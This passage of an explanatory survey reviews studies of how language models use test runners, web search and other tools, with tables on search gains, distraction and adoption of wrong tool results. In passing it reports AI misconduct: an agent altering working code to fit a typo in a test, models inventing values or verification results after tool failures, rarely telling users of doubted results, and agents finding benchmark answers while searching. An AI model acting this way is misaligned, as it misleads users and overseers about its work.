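The studies differ in more than access to the grading tests. Meta's agent used weaker models than Claude Code or Codex, which left more errors to repair. Its tasks also began with a failing test and its error trace, whereas a SWE-bench issue may be only a user's description. The studies can't show how much each difference mattered, but they suggest that developers who already have a reliable failing test should let the agent run it.

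A much smaller amount of outside information also helps. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told agents after each failed request only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair. The share of chains that ended with all hidden tests passing rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their errors after the bare message, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a passing test began to fail along the way, by three to nine points.

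In production, too, many fixes that passed their tests were not merged. Over three months in 2025, Meta's agent published 1,589 fixes. Each had passed the test that was originally failing, further automatic tests and a review by another language model. Engineers merged 405 (25.5%). Many of the rest may have been correct. Engineers never reviewed about a fifth, and nearly half of a sample of 100 comments concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. In other cases the test itself was at fault. In one, the agent had changed working code to match a typo in the test, and an engineer replied that the right fix was to correct the typo.

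## Search: when retrieved pages do not lead to a right answer

A linter or a test runner returns a verdict on the model's work. A search engine returns other people's text, and the model has to find the answer in it. Suppose a user asks how many league titles Bernardo Silva's club has won. Silva, a footballer, moved from Manchester City to Real Madrid in 2026, after many models had finished training. To answer from the web, a model has to take four steps:

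1. Write a query that asks for Silva's present club.
2. Retrieve a page that names it.
3. Pick the passage about Real Madrid over older ones about Manchester City.
4. Combine it with another passage that gives Real Madrid's number of titles.

### What four good steps add up to

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>). A model that already answers 70% of such questions correctly from memory would therefore do worse by relying on search. It would gain 19.7 points by correcting 66% of the 30% it got wrong, but lose 24.1 points by getting 34% of the other 70% wrong, for a net loss of 4.4 points.

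This assumes that the model always gives up its remembered answer. If it kept a correct remembered answer after 18% of failed searches, search would leave its accuracy unchanged, and if it always did so, its accuracy would reach about 90%. On questions the model can't answer from memory, it has no correct answer to lose, so the same search adds the full 66 points.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measured this trade-off in a model with 7 billion parameters. Retrieved passages raised its score by 8 points on facts it didn't know (81.5% of the total) and lowered it by 51.2 points on facts it knew, for an expected net loss of 3 points. Even ideal retrieval gave a net gain of only 4.2 points. The score counts only exact matches, so some answers counted as lost may have been right but worded differently.

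### Gains on recent and rare facts

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) gave four models 783 questions about facts from before May 2024 and 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. The models could use their built-in web search up to twice per question.

| Model | Older facts, no search (%) | Older facts, search available (%) | Recent facts, search available (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
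| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 |

Search added 14 to 33 points on the older facts. Kale didn't test the recent questions with search switched off, but whenever a model didn't search for one of them, its answer was wrong. Search therefore probably added 60 to 70 points on recent facts, even though accuracy with search was lower than on older facts. Much of the remaining error seems avoidable, because the same models answered 85% to 91% of the recent questions correctly when a simple program gave them a summary of the top two Google results.

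In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) found similar gains on 225 facts that had changed since mid-February 2026, such as company heads, footballers' clubs and drug labels. Excluding open questions it declined to answer, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, got 23% right from memory and 93.5% with its built-in search. Seven model configurations also judged whether statements about these facts were accurate. They were right about half the time without search, and search raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points.

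Facts that are both obscure and recent are harder to find. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) contains 335 questions that need several searches, each depending on a little-reported fact from the previous 90 days. All eleven models tested scored below 2% without tools. With web search, page reading and a Python interpreter, they scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4), a large gain that still left most questions answered wrongly. People with a search engine solved 31%.

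Older benchmarks make it harder to see what search contributes. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions on BrowseComp, a widely used set of difficult search questions, in at least one of four attempts, and tools added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points with them.

The same pattern holds for specialist knowledge. On 250 questions about fusion research, retrieval raised the average score of Gemma 4, a smaller open model, from 34.7 to about 49, but did not significantly improve GPT-5.4's, according to *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026).

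Retrieval helps most with facts the model usually gets wrong on its own, partly because there are few right answers to lose. The missing fact is also often short and self-contained, so it is easy to use once found. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that retrieval helped with factual questions mostly when it supplied a single concrete item, such as a year or a name. For grade-school mathematics, retrieval tended to return worksheets, forum posts and product listings, which were little help in working out the steps.

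### When search results conflict

For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which a web search gives conflicting or unhelpful results, and refined them until several models failed repeatedly. The table shows accuracy on the 254 questions in the Seal-Hard set. Some models used ChatGPT's built-in search, while others received Google results in their prompt.

| Model | Source of results | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
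|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | Built-in search | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Built-in search | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in search | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Built-in search | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Google results in prompt | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Google results in prompt | 22.4 | 11.0 |

With search, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions about events before 2024, which it was most likely to know about already, and rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. The size of the overall loss is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper shows accuracy falling only from 19.3% to 15.4%.

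How a model gets search results also matters. GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points with built-in search but lost 0.4 points with Google results placed in its prompt. A model that runs its own searches can reword a query that brought back poor results.

None of these scores is typical of everyday searching, because Pham and colleagues chose questions that models had failed. They used the GPT-4.1 models to select the hardest ones, which put those models at a disadvantage. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because it was tested after the questions became public and could have found them online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents finding benchmark questions, and sometimes their answers, while searching.

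Newer models also gain from search on questions of this kind. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested thirteen models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, drawn from SealQA and two other collections. All thirteen did better with search. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%. With search, the best model still got about three in ten questions wrong.

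### Text that distracts

Retrieved text can make a model's answers worse even when it contains no false statements. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks from eleven benchmarks, first with a clean prompt and then with unhelpful text added. The added text was a random document, an unrelated chat, or a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to fit the question without helping to answer it.

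On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% with a clean prompt, 81.0% with a random document and 33.0% with a hard negative. On SealQA, the hard negative lowered its score only from 65.6% to 64.0%. With a hard negative, the open model gpt-oss-120b lost under five points on MultihopRAG but almost 23 on SealQA. The damage therefore depends on the combination of model and task, so a model's result on one benchmark is a poor guide to its result on another.

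Lee and colleagues also gave models a retriever and a calculator. The models did better with these tools than without them when the prompts were clean, but worse when the prompts contained any of the three kinds of distracting text. Hard negatives are a severe test, however, because few real pages match a question so closely while being useless for answering it.

Hu and colleagues tested distraction with real web pages. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of their questions correctly when it received only the pages that contained the answer. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6%, and adding a mixture of outdated pages and pages about slightly different questions reduced it to 55.6%. For a question about the record number of Album of the Year wins, an outdated page lists two people tied at four wins. A newer page says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which is true but leaves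 out engineers and producers. A model can often handle outdated pages by relying on the newest one, but here that gives the wrong answer.

### Failures of retrieval and failures of use

When a search-assisted answer is wrong, either the model never received the information it needed or it failed to use that information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these cases in *Sufficient Context* by asking whether the retrieved text contained enough information to give a definite, plausible answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge this, and its judgements matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

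On Musique, a set of questions that require combining up to four facts, the supplied text was sufficient to answer about 45% of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 83.4% of those correctly and 49.5% of the rest, where it could still draw on memory or guess, which implies an overall accuracy of about 65%. Answering every question that had sufficient text correctly would have raised accuracy to about 72%. Retrieving sufficient text for every question would have raised it more, to about 83%, assuming that the model used the text as well as before and that the remaining questions were no harder.

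This division has a weakness because a sufficient text can be wrong. An old article that names Manchester City as Silva's club is sufficient by this definition, since it gives a definite and plausible answer. Some errors that look like failures to use the retrieved text may therefore come from following an outdated page.

Studies of newer models disagree about which kind of failure is more common. Kale had two people classify failed searches, and they attributed most failures to badly written queries or inadequate sources, and at most about 17% of any model's failures to poor use of relevant information. Hu and colleagues found that the main problem for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came after retrieval, when other pages distracted the models from the right evidence.

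Differences in method probably explain much of this. Kale asked simple factual questions, allowed two searches and assigned each failure a single cause. Hu and colleagues used harder questions and could assign several causes to one failure. To test for distraction, they reran the model with its original search results, adding the right pages if they were missing. A failure could therefore count as distraction even if the model had never found the right page.

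A model may also fail to open a relevant page that appears in its search results. Walters and colleagues gave models 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of them when it had to find the athlete's page among ten search results, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the same page in its prompt, it accepted none. For the smaller qwen3-8b, having the page in the prompt reduced the number accepted only from 16 to 8 of 49, so it often failed to use evidence it had in full. Without any evidence, it accepted just one of 50, but a model that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly on this test.

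When retrieval fails, a model would ideally answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this by removing every page that supported the right answer from a fixed collection of documents. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without search in at least one of four attempts, but only 6.2% when they searched the collection. The collection still included documents chosen to resemble the right ones, so the search was more misleading than one that returns nothing.

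### Searching too much

Some questions have no answer for a search to find. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about future events, some rested on a false assumption, and others left out a necessary detail. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. The right response to an unanswerable question is to point out the problem or ask for clarification.

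Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8% when models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. On the unanswerable ones, the share of right responses fell from about 54% to 48%, calculated from the results for each model. If both halves count equally, search improved the overall score by less than four points. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for well over half of the fall on unanswerable questions, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost an average of 2.5 points.

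Search may encourage models to answer because documents seldom state that something is unknown. The model o4-mini responded correctly 89% of the time when all the relevant evidence it retrieved suggested that a question had no answer, but only 16% of the time when all of it seemed to support some answer. These groups probably contained different kinds of questions, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

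Additional searches also help less and less. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit, the first search improved its accuracy on answerable questions the most, and the gains levelled off after about seven. Its responses to unanswerable questions kept getting worse, and the cost kept rising. Telling models they could decline to answer raised the share of right responses to unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2% across six models, but lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 1.5 points.

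### Cited answers and supported answers

Search tools usually let a model attach links to its claims, but the linked page may not support the claim. Even if it does, the claim can be false because the page is wrong or out of date. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened no page, said yes, and cited an article on PayPal's website. The article was out of date because Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO in March.

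More often, the page cited for an outdated answer contradicted it. When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers contradicted the answer, compared with six of the 694 for current answers. A user who followed the links would have discovered most of these errors.

This may be partly because models often rely on snippets, the short extracts shown in search results. With its built-in search, Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page. In tests where every model received the same search results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. The questions in the two groups may have differed, but the test with the athletes' pages also suggests that reading the page prevents some of these errors.

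## Whether the model uses the result well

After a tool returns a page or a number, the model can still misuse it. It may ignore a correct result and keep a wrong answer, or adopt a wrong result in place of a correct answer. Suppose a model works out in text that 17 × 23 is 381, and a calculator returns 391. If the model keeps 381, it ignores a correct result. If it had correctly worked out 391 but then entered 18 × 23 by mistake, switching to the calculator's 414 would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

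### When to follow a tool that disagrees

Let *a* be the model's accuracy without the tool, and *t* the tool's accuracy on the same questions. (In the section on test runners, *t* stood for the share of correct attempts that pass the tests.) If their errors are independent, the tool is right and the model wrong in a share *t*(1 − *a*) of cases, and the model is right and the tool wrong in a share *a*(1 − *t*). When they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the tool are therefore:

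***t*(1 − *a*) to *a*(1 − *t*)**

If a model's accuracy is 0.85 and the tool's is 0.95, the odds are 0.1425 to 0.0425, or more than three to one, in favour of the tool, so the model should follow it. If the tool's accuracy is 0.70, the odds are 0.105 to 0.255, so the model should keep its own answer. The odds favour the tool whenever its accuracy, *t*, is greater than the model's, *a*, so the model should use the answer from whichever is more accurate.

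Whether a model should trust its own answer or the tool's depends on how accurate each is on that kind of question. A model that is right 85% of the time overall may be right on nearly every two-digit sum, and a search engine that is reliable on geography may be poor on last week's news. Both answers can also be wrong. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had models answer the same questions once from memory and once with tools. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of the questions. In those cases, the tool-assisted answer was right about half the time, the answer from memory was right about a fifth of the time, and both were wrong in the remaining 30%.

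The gain from a tool depends on how often the model follows it when it is right and when it is wrong. Let *c* be the share of right returns that the model follows when its own answer is wrong, and *w* the share of wrong returns that it follows when its own answer is right. The repair rate is then *tc* and the break rate (1 − *t*)*w*, which gives:

**net gain = (1 − *a*)*tc* − *a*(1 − *t*)*w***

A model that can't tell right returns from wrong ones follows both equally often, so *c* = *w* and the gain reduces to *c*(*t* − *a*). For the model above, following every return gains 10 points with the better tool and loses 15 with the poorer one. The poorer tool could still add 10.5 points if the model followed only the right returns.

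### Right returns that models ignore

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models that write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems. One problem was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The model reasoned its way to 18. Its program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model still answered 18.

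In one study, researchers used a language model to review more than 32,000 attempts. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning conflicted with the program's output. In every combination of four models and four problem sets, the model had ignored correct program output in at least 15% of the errors.

Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code. At each position in the code, the model gives its most likely token some probability *p*, and the confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

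***C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)<sup>1/*n*</sup>**

If the confidence score *C* is at least 0.96, the harness inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, the sentence tells it to improve the code or reconsider its reasoning. Across eight models, this raised average accuracy on five problem sets by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The largest gain, from 61.7% to 69.2%, came mostly from two contests with only 30 and 40 problems. Accuracy was lower when the threshold was so low that the model always trusted the program or so high that it never did, so the confidence score seems to matter, not just the extra sentence.

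For a model that solves 60% of its problems, 15% of errors is only 6% of all answers. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often models ignored a tool's return, as a share of all tasks that needed a tool. The returns contradicted values that a model was likely to remember. Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the return in only 0.7% to 5.5% of these tasks, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in 11% and Llama-3.1-8B in 30%. However, the benchmark always treats the return as right, so it can't penalise a model for copying whatever a tool sends back.

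### Wrong returns that models adopt

For *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the researchers deliberately corrupted what three tools returned to 14 models:

- **Search:** The models answered 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote real search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
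- **Sub-agent:** The models asked a second model, the sub-agent, to summarise papers and novels. In each summary, the researchers had replaced one main claim with a false one. The summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, described a design based on convolution instead of attention.
- **Code executor:** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems. The harness multiplied or divided every number that a program printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed its sign in half of the problems.

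The adoption rate is how often wrong content reaches the final answer when the model receives it. The override rate, *w* in the formula above, is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool.

| Average over 14 models | Search (%) | Sub-agent (%) | Code executor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Adoption rate | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
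| Override rate | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |

The researchers made the returned results wrong on purpose, so these rates don't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use. If an interpreter's output were wrong for the question in 2% of cases, an override rate of 33.5% would make only about 0.7% of right answers wrong, assuming that natural errors were as convincing as the planted ones. Following an interpreter is also usually sensible, since interpreters very rarely miscalculate.

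Models have less excuse when the tool's result is obviously wrong. In a harsher version of the test, the executor's numbers were off by a factor of between 2 and 101, and models still adopted 24.5% of them. Running 1 + 1 would have exposed the fault, because the executor distorted every number it printed. When search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, models adopted it in 12.6% of cases.

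The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without the executor. When the executor gave them wrong output, they adopted it on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve without it, while Muse-Glimmer-30B did so on less than 5%. But with search, even the most resistant model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, adopted 41% of the plausible wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. Because the sample was small, the margin of error for Sonnet 5's override rate is wide, from 14% to 55%.

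Six models adopted a wrong calculation result 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the same output was in the user's message. For search results, the two rates were about equal. The comparison isn't exact, because the conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools.

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, tested a tool that makes mistakes without anyone corrupting it. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B sorted research papers into 40 subjects and could call a graph neural network, which predicts a paper's subject from the papers it is linked to by citations. The agent's answer matched the network's prediction at least 97.6% of the time, although the network was right on only 30% to 71% of papers, depending on how often linked papers shared a subject.

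By the trust rule, following the network was better than ignoring it, since without any tool the agent was right on only 16% to 42% of papers. But the tool also provided a score that flagged predictions likely to be wrong, and in 83% of cases the agent made a single call, read the prediction and never checked the score. Larger models followed the network more closely, with agreement averaging 60% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 98% for the one with 7 billion.

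### Doubts that don't change the answer

A model may adopt a wrong tool result even after questioning it. Yang and colleagues examined the full reasoning of two Qwen3 models in cases where they adopted a wrong number from the code executor. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these cases, and the right value appeared in their reasoning in 73% and 64%. However, the researchers counted even remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts, and a model may mention a value without endorsing it. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano mentioned conflicts much less often, but the researchers had only summaries of their reasoning.

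Users rarely learn of these doubts. Across search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a wrong tool result warned the user about it. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and excluding that model lowers the figure to 1.5%.

The researchers also fitted linear probes to the hidden states of three models after the code executor's first return. The probes separated correct returns from corrupted ones almost perfectly. This shows that the hidden states differ, but not that the models can act on the difference. When the researchers shifted the hidden states in the direction associated with corrupted returns, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong numbers and gave more correct answers. The other two models also adopted fewer wrong numbers, but their accuracy didn't improve in the same way. The strongest shift lowered accuracy in all three models even when the returns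 were correct.

### Making models more sceptical

Most attempts to stop models from adopting wrong tool results also affect how they treat correct ones. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 542 factual questions, giving each model a correct result in one run and a wrong one in another. When their own answer was wrong, four small models followed the correct result 86% to 93% of the time. They kept a correct answer of their own only 7% to 17% of the time when the tool gave a wrong one. None of the 120 responses checked by hand mentioned that the tool's result and the model's own answer disagreed.

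Further training made Mistral-7B much more sceptical. It kept its right answers in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%, but it followed right returns in only 57.9%, down from 86.0%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the tool, as the formula for net gain shows when applied to a model with an accuracy of 0.85:

| Tool accuracy | Net gain at Mistral's original rates (points) | Net gain at its rates after training (points) |
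|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +8.5 | +6.3 |
| 0.70 | −13.7 | −5.8 |

This trade-off doesn't always occur. The same training raised the share of correct answers that Gemma-2-9B kept by 17 percentage points and the share of correct tool results it followed by 5.6 points. Warning Llama-3.1-8B in the prompt that the tool might be unreliable raised the share of correct answers it kept by 13 points but lowered the share of correct tool results it followed by 7 points.

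Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models: check tool returns against the model's own knowledge and the demands of the task ("compare"), investigate conflicts with further tool calls ("verify"), and report conflicts to the user ("disclose"). The table gives accuracy when the returns were right and the adoption rate when they were wrong.

| Tool and measure | No instruction (%) | Compare (%) | Verify (%) | Disclose (%) |
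|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

"Compare" reduced adoption of wrong results the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also lowered accuracy when the tool's result was right. "Verify" reduced adoption by 4 to 10 points with almost no loss of accuracy, so it is the best starting point for a developer. Even so, models adopted 70% of the wrong search results.

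Labeling search results by reliability helped slightly. Adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3% when results carried a "low reliability" label and the prompt told models to consider it. A "high reliability" label left adoption almost unchanged, at 74.9%. Developers can use such labels only if they have an independent way to judge which results are reliable. Training gave small or inconsistent improvements. The best result, for Qwen3-30B, cut adoption by 4.7 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the tool returned correct results.

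Instructions also don't reliably settle every conflict. The security alerts, for example, led models to remove a setting their task required.

### When a misleading return is worse than none

A model that rejects a tool's result has to answer without that result. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received accurate, misleading or uninformative results, while keeping the prompt and available actions the same. The first two rows of the table show word overlap with the right answer, and the other rows show accuracy.

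| Task and model | Accurate returns | No information | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Accuracy was far lower with misleading returns than with none in every row, but not necessarily because the agents relied on them. With misleading search results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 allowed steps, so it may often have run out of steps before reaching an answer. Its 11% accuracy at checking claims is also well below guessing, which suggests missing or non-committal verdicts.

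Repeated bad search results did more harm than a single one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading, not far below the 44.8 it scored when all searches were accurate.

The researchers also tested a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the results if they disagreed. With 70% of returns corrupted, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. This may be partly because Llama could answer few questions on its own. It scored only 2.9 with no information, compared with Qwen's 22.3. Qwen gained mainly on questions it could already answer without search. A sceptical prompt added between 1.4 and 5.7 points across the two models and three levels of corruption. All of these models are old, and stronger ones may give better answers when search results are discarded.

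### Values that no tool returned

When a tool returns nothing usable, the model sometimes gives the user a value anyway. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by requesting facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and making every tool call fail. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 688 such requests under a prompt that told it to base its answer on the value returned. In 14.1% of its responses, it either stated a value that the tool's output didn't support or gave a false reason for having none. Nearly all of these responses stated a value.

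The result depended on whether the return was marked as an error. When it was, the model reported the failure honestly every time. When the return was marked "ok" but contained no usable value, the rate of false responses depended on what was there instead:

| What the return contained | False responses (%) |
|---|---|
| A "redacted" marker | 45.3 |
| Corrupted text | 23.3 |
| Outdated or expired information | 18.6 |
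| Data without the requested field | 14.0 |
| An empty result | 8.1 |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5 |

These figures include responses that passed on the unusable text as if it were the answer. A user is more likely to notice the error when the balance is given as "#Zx!!" than when it is an invented sum of money.

The most effective remedy was telling models to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. This cut false responses from 14.1% to 0.9%, improving 92 responses and making one worse. Telling models to check what the tool returned, without giving them a set way to report failure, cut false responses only to 6.5%. The status line also worked with the standard prompts of three widely used agent frameworks, reducing false responses under one, CrewAI, from 28.3% to 6.1%. But every tool result in this benchmark was unusable, so the findings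 don't show whether the status line also leads models to reject good results.

Developers can also fix part of the problem outside the model. Sethi and colleagues suggest having the tool's software mark unusable returns as errors before the model receives them, but they didn't test this. Marking errors wouldn't help when the model never calls the tool. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to call a verification tool before going on, but it invented results without calling any tool. The harness can detect this by checking its record of tool calls.

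## What the presence of a tool costs

A tool can lower a model's accuracy before it returns anything. Protocol overhead is the accuracy that a model loses to the tool-calling format and loop before any useful result arrives. Adding a tool lengthens the prompt, usually requires the model to write its requests and answers in a fixed format, and may lead it to stop reasoning and wait for a result. These effects may explain why GPT-5.2 did worse on simple school problems when it had a Python interpreter, which it rarely called.

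### Adding a calculator in stages

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, measured this overhead by giving three models a calculator one part at a time. They used 500 grade-school word problems, each in its original form and in four versions padded with irrelevant or repetitive sentences. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. A padded version adds that Marcus sold clips to other customers. Each model answered every version under four conditions:

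- **Plain reasoning:** The model worked through the steps in text, without a tool.
- **Format only:** The prompt followed the style of a tool-calling prompt, but there was no tool to call.
- **No-op tool:** The model could call the calculator, but the calculator returned nothing useful.
- **Working tool:** The calculator returned real results.

If *A* is the accuracy under each condition, the total effect of the tool splits into three parts:

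***A*<sub>working</sub> − *A*<sub>plain</sub> = (*A*<sub>format</sub> − *A*<sub>plain</sub>) + (*A*<sub>no-op</sub> − *A*<sub>format</sub>) + (*A*<sub>working</sub> − *A*<sub>no-op</sub>)**

The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the total. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.72% of the problems with plain reasoning. It lost 3.96 percentage points to the format and another 37.92 to the calling loop, which left it at 48.84%. Real results from the calculator restored 27.76 points, bringing it to 76.60%, still 14.12 points below plain reasoning.

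| Questions and model | Plain reasoning (%) | Format only (%) | No-op tool (%) | Working tool (%) | Total effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, Qwen3-4B | 85.44 | 84.84 | 30.64 | 52.08 | −33.36 |
| Word problems, Qwen3-32B | 91.40 | 78.56 | 50.92 | 75.76 | −15.64 |
| Word problems, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72 | 86.76 | 48.84 | 76.60 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.79 | 70.92 | 56.69 | 72.32 | −2.47 |
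| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.15 | 83.98 | 82.07 | 83.03 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06 | 85.66 | 84.87 | 86.44 | −0.62 |

The losses were much smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. For these questions, the models had tools to search and read the supplied text, compare values and calculate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the losses were smaller because a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or from memory, whereas one bad step ruins a chain of arithmetic.

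The study's counts imply that tools corrected 79 of GPT-4.1-mini's 1,785 HotpotQA answers and made 90 correct ones wrong. On the word problems, the calculator corrected 55 of 2,500 answers and made 408 correct ones wrong, or 18% of those the model had right without it.

Even without padding, the calculator lowered accuracy on the word problems, from 93.2% to 75.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, from 94.0% to 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, and from 91.0% to 51.2% for Qwen3-4B. These drops are larger than the averages in the table, because padding harmed plain reasoning more than it harmed tool use. On the original HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with tools than without.

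Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak gains to high capability overlap, which is the share of apparently helped cases that a model also solves by plain reasoning, without the tool. They counted a case as helped if the model solved it with the working tool but not with the no-op one. On the word problems, GPT-4.1-mini had 780 such cases and solved 744 of them (95%) by plain reasoning. The overlap was 94% for Qwen3-32B and 90% for Qwen3-4B. However, the models solved 85% to 91% of all the word problems by plain reasoning, so almost any subset would show a high overlap.

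The overlap on HotpotQA is more informative. It was 88% for Qwen3-4B, 67% for Qwen3-32B and 56% for GPT-4.1-mini, even though the two stronger models solved at least 84% of all the questions without tools. The tools therefore seem to have given the stronger models something they lacked, but only on 19 questions for Qwen3-32B and 25 for GPT-4.1-mini.

### What an empty return does to a model

A no-op tool can exaggerate the overhead because a model may depend on a result that the tool never returns. The tool prompt in this study told models to use the calculator, not mental math, for all arithmetic. A model that follows this instruction can't finish a problem when the calculator returns nothing. Part of GPT-4.1-mini's 37.92-point loss may come from following the prompt, and part of the 27.76 points that the working calculator restored may only undo that part of the loss.

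Comparing the format-only condition with the working tool avoids this problem. On the word problems, accuracy still falls by 10.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.8 for Qwen3-4B, but by only 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Most of Qwen3-32B's total loss came from the format alone.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports models being misled in this way. It tested six open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, with working tools and with tools that always answered "no information". On questions about financial tables, four of the models kept calling the empty tools until they reached their call limit in 17% to 68% of attempts.

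The table shows average accuracy over the six models, calculated from the study's results.

| Subject of the questions | Reasoning without tools (%) | Empty tools (%) | Working tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 53.2 | 44.0 | 92.2 |
| Graphs (networks of linked points) | 88.0 | 74.8 | 93.5 |
| Written music | 42.8 | 41.7 | 54.8 |
| Financial tables | 70.3 | 44.7 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics | 77.3 | 64.8 | 67.7 |

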